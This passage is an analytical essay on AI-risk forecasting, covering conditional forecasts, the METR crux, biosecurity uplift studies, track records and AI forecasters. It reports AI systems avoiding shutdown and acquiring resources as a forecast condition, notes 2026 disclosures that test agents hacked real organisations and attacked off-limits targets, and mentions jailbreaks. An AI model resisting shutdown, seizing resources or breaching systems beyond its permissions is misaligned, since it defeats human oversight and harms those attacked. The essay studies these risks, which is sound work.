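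The interviewers spoke for about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so they were not a representative sample. An interviewer usually began by asking for the person's current estimate. The interviewee then brainstormed events that would raise the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, often 2030. They chose one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

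Interviewees rarely had time to define their events precisely, so FRI staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules. One idea was that AI systems might start to take away people's freedoms. The finished question resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, or do one of several similar things.

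Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 debate spent about a minute on each question to help narrow the list. The researchers then compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms. On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

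The highest-scoring interview question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The highest-scoring platform question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

The comparison favored the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters helped choose them and then judged them, while the platform questions were the ones that had attracted the most users. People on those platforms choose questions for many reasons, and few are looking for evidence about extinction. A fairer test would have screened a large set of platform questions for informativeness in the same way. However, the researchers deliberately kept two interview questions that had done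 poorly in the screening, which lowered the interview questions' average.

The results suggest that experts think about topics that the platforms neglect. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but only 7% on the platforms, where questions about technical progress were more common. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions and agreed with the superforecasters that the one about lost freedoms was the best for 2030. A yes would multiply the superforecasters' average estimate by about 13 and the experts' by 1.9. But part of the question's score came from one person with a very strong opinion, and every question barely changed at least one person's estimate.

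The method is expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews or using language models to help. Anyone can now forecast ten of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a tournament scheduled to run from August 2024 to July 2100.

### Whether people know what will change their minds

All these scores rely on people predicting how they would react. Questions begin to resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from then on whether forecasters update as they said they would. Until then, the best available test is whether people give consistent answers.

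Participants in the 2023 debate often gave different answers when they forecast nearly the same question twice. They forecast the METR question once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour, with only slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The median skeptic's probability of catastrophe, given the finding, was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. Answers to the question about deadly AI events differed even more. If the events happened, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would be 37% according to the quick version, well above where it started, but 17% according to the longer one. Differences in wording may explain part of this, but a score based on the size of an update can't be reliable if the update's direction changes between versions.

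The researchers also never asked people what they would believe if an event did not happen. They calculated those beliefs from the averaging rule, which Carlsmith has admitted to breaking. This matters a great deal for the METR question, because most of the expected agreement comes from a negative answer. A concerned person whose forecast should fall from 25% to 22.78% by 2030 under the rule might instead conclude that the danger will come later than expected.

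One skeptic caught himself breaking the rule during the project. Asked how likely he was to change his forecast in the next seven years, he said about 50%, and added that any change would almost certainly be upward. He then realized that his forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold. Thinking about future evidence did change his mind, though only from one in a hundred million to one in ten million.

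Guessing what will persuade other people may be even harder. To screen questions for the conditional trees project, FRI asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to predict which questions the experts would find informative. The experts later rated the chosen questions no higher than the others.

### Whether the questions were clear enough to resolve

A crux can also fail because people disagree about what it means. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would pursue resources and self-preservation as steps toward other aims. But a question that required four peer-reviewed examples of this had no value to the median participant in either group. Some participants thought researchers could easily produce such examples, and one called his own forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who judged the examples.

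People can interpret the answer to even a clearly worded question in different ways. If the US passed strict AI regulations, they might make AI safer, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. FRI asked participants only for the risk of catastrophe if the event occurred, and it believes that most of them considered what the event would suggest about earlier developments. People may also picture different events when they read the same words. If asked to assume that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine a struggle with a government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the question's criteria.

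The question about US economic growth was probably the easiest to resolve, since official statistics would settle it, but it had no value for most people. The more valuable questions often depended on experts' judgment. For example, a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether someone had solved the alignment problem, so skeptics had little reason to accept the verdict.

The METR question's detailed rules leave room for dispute. An AI must be able to resist attempts to shut it down "in the wild", yet evaluators may rely on tests that closely simulate real conditions. An AI that rents computers from several companies and restarts itself whenever one copy goes down might satisfy a loose reading, but a strict reader might insist that it break into a secure data center. The evaluators set their own standard for what counts as effective, and if projects disagree, a panel of experts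 must work out what most of them believe. The deadline also differs between FRI's summary, which gives it as "before 2030", and the formal rules, which allow until December 31, 2030.

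## What happens when a condition that forecasters named comes true

A conditional forecast is the probability a forecaster assigns to one event on the assumption that another happens. If the assumed event does happen, the forecaster is committed to adopting that probability, unless they have learned something else that matters. Most of the conditions from the 2023 debate won't resolve until 2030, but forecasters in another FRI study named a condition in biology that came true within months.

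### The forecast about virologists

For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls the study the largest so far of expert views on how large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, might help someone use biological weapons. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

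The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. FRI then described thirteen abilities that LLMs might have and asked for a separate estimate for each, assuming LLMs had that ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests knowledge of how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

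A consistent forecaster can't give more than a 20% chance to an event that would make an epidemic five times as likely, so these numbers imply that the experts thought the match unlikely. That fits their views on timing, since the scenario set the evaluation in early 2026 and most of them expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030.

FRI asked about safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. So the experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% forecast is for the influenza scenario and doesn't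 measure how much safeguards would help once an AI matched the virologists.

The median forecast is lower for the scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza than for the one in which an AI had done well on a test, though the first would surely put the world in more danger. The medians may come from different people, and some experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of other abilities. Still, the experts probably weren't making precise distinctions between the scenarios, so it is safer to read 1.5% as a sign that they expected a several-fold increase in risk than as an exact estimate.

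### How the condition came true

FRI worked with the biosecurity organization SecureBio to compare virologists with AI on the test. They found that OpenAI's model o3 already matched the top-performing virologists as of April 2025. The comparison came after the forecasts, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, so nobody could have picked the condition with the result in mind. FRI thinks AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

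Other scores on the same test are easy to mistake for this result. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post that summarizes AI companies' evaluations, reports that AI outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties. That compares AI with individuals, whereas the forecast was about the best team. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on only the 107 of the 279 questions that don't need images, and warns against treating them as a score on the whole test. FRI's own wording also varies slightly, since it reports that o3 can "match" the virologists but charts when people expected AI to "outperform" them.

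FRI's published summary doesn't report a second round in which the same people gave new estimates after hearing about o3. The 1.5% is therefore only a record of what experts said they would think. The result proved most of them wrong about timelines, but the summary doesn't show whether they then raised their estimates of the risk.

### What happened when novices did the work

A trial in a real laboratory gave less alarming results. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them work alone for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers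 (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing.

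The LLM group made more partial progress. Its members succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and more of the LLM group completed the step in 21 cases. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

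### Why the test and the trial disagree

The participants could use o3. The model that had matched top virologists on the test did not noticeably help beginners finish the job.

One reason is that experts wrote the test's questions, in technical language. A beginner in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognize a bad answer. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with LLMs requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

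The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and everyone had received just four hours of training in using them. More skilled users might have done better. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more time with the models would not necessarily have helped.

The wording of the 1.5% forecast makes it depend on the test, not the trial. But the experts were forecasting epidemics, and presumably cared about the test as a sign of what people could do with AI's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test, the VCT, as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The trial is much better evidence of how much AI would help beginners. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can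 spot a model's mistakes, and the test may be the better guide to how much AI would help them.

The trial should therefore lower an estimate of 1.5%, but not necessarily to 0.3%. Suppose an expert had attributed half of the added 1.2 points to beginners and half to trained people. If the trial persuaded this expert that beginners gain nothing, the estimate would fall to 0.9%. Even that reduction may be too large, because the forecast is about 2028 and the trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

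Because the trial was small, its results are also compatible with effects that would matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% under two conditions. AI would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of operational risk would also have to find significant results. In the trial, the LLM group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's, but the 95% range for the main result extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. That would be a success rate of about 17%, a gain of almost 11 points. The trial therefore makes a ten-point gain look unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out, and its tasks were easier than making influenza.

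### How forecasters responded to the trial

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people would complete the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
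| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

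The starting figure is more revealing than the drop. Parry and colleagues ran the first survey after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median was 0.3%, the same figure the experts in the earlier study had given without assuming a match. If the new respondents had reasoned as those experts said they would, the median should have been around 1.5%, or perhaps higher, because this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. FRI doesn't identify the two panels as the same people, and some respondents may not have heard about o3's score. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that meeting the condition made forecasters more worried.

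The new survey tied its conditional forecasts to trials instead of tests. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The respondents didn't expect such results soon. After learning the first trial's results, they predicted that 7% of an LLM group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The earlier experts had also thought the condition in their forecasts was years from being met.

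### Fair reasons and moving standards

An expert who stayed at 0.3% after o3's result could argue that AI companies' safeguards keep most people from getting at what a model knows. But the experts' 0.4% forecast assumed legally required screening of DNA orders as well as protection against jailbreaks, so better filters alone don't justify it. Safeguards also can't explain the beginners' poor results, because Hong and colleagues had switched the classifiers off.

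The expert could also say that a test score no longer seems to be enough evidence. The trial gives a reason to think so, because it showed how little a high score can mean for a beginner. But the standard can keep rising. After a successful trial with a laboratory virus, a skeptic could ask for one with influenza, which nobody could responsibly run, and after that the only evidence left to ask for would be an actual attack. Worried people can likewise always dismiss a reassuring laboratory trial because it used old models, since trials take months to run and publish. The forecasts about a repeat trial offer some protection against both problems, because respondents have already said how much each result should count.

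### The demonstration that skeptics asked for

The skeptics in the 2023 debate had asked for real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as a finding by METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computer systems of real organizations, and outside evaluators saw a model attack off-limits targets in a simulation. These were demonstrations of dangerous abilities in the ordinary sense, but they do not by themselves meet the wording of the METR question, because an agent can break into a computer without being able to copy itself, keep hold of resources or avoid shutdown. The question also requires an evaluator to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities, and it stays open until the end of 2030.

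Hacking alone was unlikely to change the skeptics' forecasts much. One of FRI's questions in 2023 was about cyberattacks. The median skeptic's estimate would be 0.12% if the answer turned out to be yes and 0.10% if it was no. It would be 0.20% if an AI system that had cost at least $10 million sought power and its developers tried to disable it for that reason. A skeptic who barely changes their forecast after hearing about the 2026 incidents is therefore behaving much as the group said it would.

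Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in 2024, so it can't show whether any skeptic or concerned participant has changed their estimates since. To find out, someone would have to ask the same 22 people the original questions again and compare their new estimates with the ones they had said they would hold.

The skeptic who doubted that a positive METR finding would be bad news also pointed out that the question didn't require the AI to harm anyone or to be able to improve itself. Because he gave these reasons in 2023, he could repeat them after a positive finding without making up an excuse. They also mean that the METR question was a weak test of his view.

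The debate gave one possible example of how stated and actual updates can differ. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them cited growing political and public attention when they lowered their forecasts during the project. Both answers may have been sincere, since general attention is not the same as a specific law.

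## Whether a good forecasting record should persuade, and whether it does

When two people can't settle a question by argument, they can compare how often each has been right before. On AI risk, this seems to favor the skeptics, most of whom became superforecasters by being right about questions that looked only a year or two ahead. The dispute, however, is about 2100. In September 2025, FRI published a test of whether accuracy on short-term questions bears on that dispute. It scored the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament and compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks.

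### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four outcomes that occurred. Three are scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

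| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times.

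In both fields, the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but the pattern is a reason to wonder how much of the AI experts' success came from insight rather than enthusiasm for their own field.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about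 one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule has also been right about human extinction so far, but that is no reason to rely on it for forecasts about 2100.

### Why accuracy did not track views on risk

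FRI then sorted the participants into four bands by how accurately they had predicted events, and compared the bands' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the same tournament, the people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower estimates of AI risk.

One possible reason is that 38 questions are too few to show who is skilled. Suppose the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is −0.3, so that more skilled forecasters tend to give lower estimates. If skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, researchers will observe a correlation of about −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15. Chance alone can produce a correlation of that size in a sample of 150 people, so researchers could have missed a real but modest link.

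The participants may also have been too similar in skill, since FRI had chosen all of them for their expertise or their forecasting records. If so, differences in skill couldn't explain much of the difference in their opinions, and the result would leave open whether a far better forecaster would view the danger differently.

Alternatively, forecasting skill may decline over longer horizons. A forecaster can do well on next year's questions by looking up base rates and following the news, but neither habit obviously helps with the year 2100. Evidence on this is scarce because researchers don't want to wait fifty years for a result. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts as the only encouraging evidence.

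The last possibility is that the risk depends on things the questions didn't cover. Two people can agree about next year's score on a mathematics test and still disagree about whether a powerful AI would turn against people, or whether anyone could stop it. More questions would help if the problem is luck, and a more varied sample would help if it is the narrow range of skill. Neither would help here, because even a perfect record on exam scores and the price of hydrogen wouldn't change this part of the dispute. This seems the most likely of the four explanations, given how much the two groups still disagreed when the follow-up survey had them assume the same date for AGI, but the data can't rule out the others.

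More tournament questions resolve in 2030, and FRI plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years have different long-run views from those who are less accurate. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

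### What the AI surprises are worth

A worried reader might object that hydrogen prices have nothing to do with AI and that only the AI questions should count. On those four outcomes the experts did better, and the table's last column gives the likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 65

Someone who started undecided about which group had the more accurate view of AI progress would then be 98.5% sure it was the experts.

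But the results aren't independent. The same general improvement in language models raised all these scores, and a forecaster who had foreseen it in 2022 would have given higher probabilities for all four results. If the four are really one surprise, together they give about the same ratio as any one of them, perhaps 2 to 4, and the undecided reader should be between 67% and 80% sure. The right ratio is probably a little higher, since olympiad gold takes abilities that a reading test doesn't measure, but it is much nearer to 4 than to 65.

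Either way, the ratio compares two groups' views of AI progress, not a world in which AI kills everyone with one in which it doesn't. A superforecaster who started at the group's median of 0.38% and mistakenly multiplied the odds of extinction by 65 would end up at about 20%, far above the experts' own median of 3%.

How much the superforecaster should update on extinction itself depends on how much more probable these four results were if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. The ratio may be slightly above 1, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe and more years of the century for something to go wrong. But it can't be very large for someone who thinks that even highly capable AI would almost certainly leave people alive. In the follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median only from 0.225% to 1%. Four good exam results are much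 weaker evidence than AGI, so by the superforecasters' own figures they justify a smaller rise.

Someone outside the dispute might instead use the record to decide how much to trust each group. Giving the two groups equal weight on extinction produces an estimate of about 1.7%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. If the experts' better record on AI progress carried over in full, weighting them 3 to 1 would raise the estimate to 2.3%. Even at 65 to 1, it would be just under 3%. This method can never produce an estimate above the experts' own 3%, and it is generous to assume that skill at predicting exam scores carries over in full to predicting extinction.

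### Records of people who expect powerful AI soon

Forecasters with short timelines also cite their track records. *AI 2027* says in its author list that Kokotajlo's earlier AI predictions "have held up well" and that Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The scenario contained enough numbers for its authors to grade themselves a year later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual AI progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario had AI reaching some level in six months and it took twelve, progress on that measure would be at 50% of the predicted pace. The paper puts progress in 2025 at roughly 65%.

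The scenario's errors went in both directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The overall grade is 58% to 66% when the graders average over categories, and 75% to 84% when they average over the 15 individual predictions. They prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. Progress in the length of coding task AI could handle was 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

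The forecast of AI's contribution to AI research scored badly partly because the starting estimate was revised. In a reply published at Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, one of the graders explains that the authors had mostly changed their minds about how much AI was already helping at the start. That part of the low grade doesn't reflect an actual slowdown.

The authors judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but these are weaker evidence than the numerical ones. They concede that one long passage, on how companies train models, was already true when they published it. A reader complained that the scenario predicted companies would update models "frequently" without defining the word, which makes that prediction hard to prove wrong.

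It is also unclear what would make a scenario wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though every detail made the whole less likely. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A pace of 65% therefore can't be scored like a probability. Readers can't tell whose view it supports without knowing what pace a believer in slower progress had expected, and when Lifland and his coauthors met with Narayanan and Kapoor, they found no strong disagreements about the near term.

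The grade also covers only timelines. The authors calculate that if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power slows. No prediction for 2025 tested whether superintelligence would then turn on people.

A fairer comparison would put the same questions to people with short and long timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this with 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, so the group was not a cross-section of opinion.

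As a group, they did well on most of the tests of AI ability. For example, they predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They did worse on effects in the wider world:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
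| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting results on the tests of AI ability than people who expected them later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). This is understandable because people can have long timelines and still expect high test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree largely about how well the tests measure progress toward AGI, so a test score can't show which of them is right.

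The error on public concern may matter more for the risk debate than the error on revenue. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate had lowered their forecasts partly because politicians and the public were becoming more aware of the danger. If worried forecasters tend to overestimate future public alarm, some of that reduction was premature.

### Choosing winners afterwards

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right," but notes exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, earlier than he had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years before he expected. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

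The post is still impressive, but readers could tell only afterwards, and many people write about the future of AI. Suppose 100 people each make five yes-or-no predictions. Five of them are skilled and get each prediction right 90% of the time, while the other 95 guess. About three of the skilled people (5 × 0.9⁵ = 2.95) and about three of the guessers (95 × 0.5⁵ = 2.97) will get all five right. A person with a perfect record therefore has only about an even chance of being skilled.

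Readers seldom hear about the people who were wrong, though *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and grades it "mostly false". Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would arrive at HOC, his company, by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open problems in mathematics, that year. None did. (A 60% forecast that fails isn't a blunder by itself, but it belongs in the count.)

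The remedy is to choose the forecaster first and then check their next predictions. *AI 2027* comes close to this, because Kokotajlo was already known for his 2021 post when he and his colleagues published it. The new predictions had the direction right but were too fast. That result is a more trustworthy guide to his skill than the 2021 post.

People can also cite the forecasting records of whole fields selectively in the same way. Those who argue that forecasters always underestimate AI can cite the 2022 tournament, or an earlier one on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which, according to Open Philanthropy, forecasters also underestimated progress on standard tests. Those who disagree can cite Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked AI researchers' 2016 forecasts on 32 milestones and judged their timing "just right" overall.

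Forecasters can make selection harder by committing to more predictions in advance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for setting a date for its prediction but puts the chance that it comes true at around 6%. Its author, who works on AI safety, wishes the company had also said what it expected to happen along the way, so that outsiders could begin scoring the forecast long before the deadline.

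### AI forecasters as judges

Each camp has reasons to distrust the other's forecasters, so a third party with a good record would be useful. AI systems are the newest candidates. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

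On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41.

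Metaculus holds contests between people and bots. In early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points.

FRI's comparison did not find a difference, but there could still be one, and its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but FRI also concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

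Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying market prices. FRI had earlier found that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line*, a separate analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. This objection is more serious for disputes about AI risk than the one about the old baseline, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and so there is no trustworthy market price to copy.

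AI systems also share a weakness with the people they would be judging, since the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which Alexander counts as another miss. Some experts told him that there may be no special problem, because AI abilities rise together and several years of misses could amount to one correlated failure. The same question, whether to treat results as independent or correlated, decides between 65 to 1 and 3 to 1 in the tournament. Other experts suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI.

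Telling an AI forecaster to assume short timelines doesn't fix this. FRI staff told Alexander that the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies. About a year earlier, FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions in general, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. This seriously limits AI forecasters as judges of AI risk, because the cruxes that might settle the dispute are all conditional forecasts.

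Such answers are hard even to check, because history can't be rerun. FRI is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see how often each outcome follows. This should show whether AI systems can tell cause from coincidence in the game, though not whether they can do so in real politics.

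The systems' progress may still help decide between two of the camps. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Alexander generally disagrees with them but hasn't found a decisive answer to this argument. He expects to have a good idea of who is right within a year, and a decisive result within two. If AI became much better than people at forecasting, that would be evidence against the view that human ability is near the limit in such fields, but much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous.

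### Whether readers defer to a record

Alexander asked the same two systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch estimated 1% and Preseen 2.2%. His own movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment but decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at. He admits that this looks bad in an essay about how other people will stubbornly ignore AI forecasters.

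His excuse is reasonable, since the systems earned their record by forecasting near-term elections and wars. But he had accepted a similar extrapolation three years earlier, when the tournament persuaded him to lower his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. His account of these two decisions isn't enough to show why he treated them differently. Perhaps the people in the tournament seemed more relevant to him, or perhaps it is easier to accept a forecast that doesn't threaten a current project.

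Evidence from groups is no more encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the experts worked alongside superforecasters for months but did not adopt their view. In the 2023 debate, both camps were willing to defer to others, but each chose people it already trusted. These preferences might reflect honest judgments about whose record is relevant, or just who each side spends time with.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes an FRI survey from early 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Many respondents added that beating the benchmark would mean little. One respondent pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually beat it by luck. These objections came before the July results, so they weren't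 excuses made up afterwards. The objections suggest that AI forecasters will have trouble impressing the people who know most about forecasting records.

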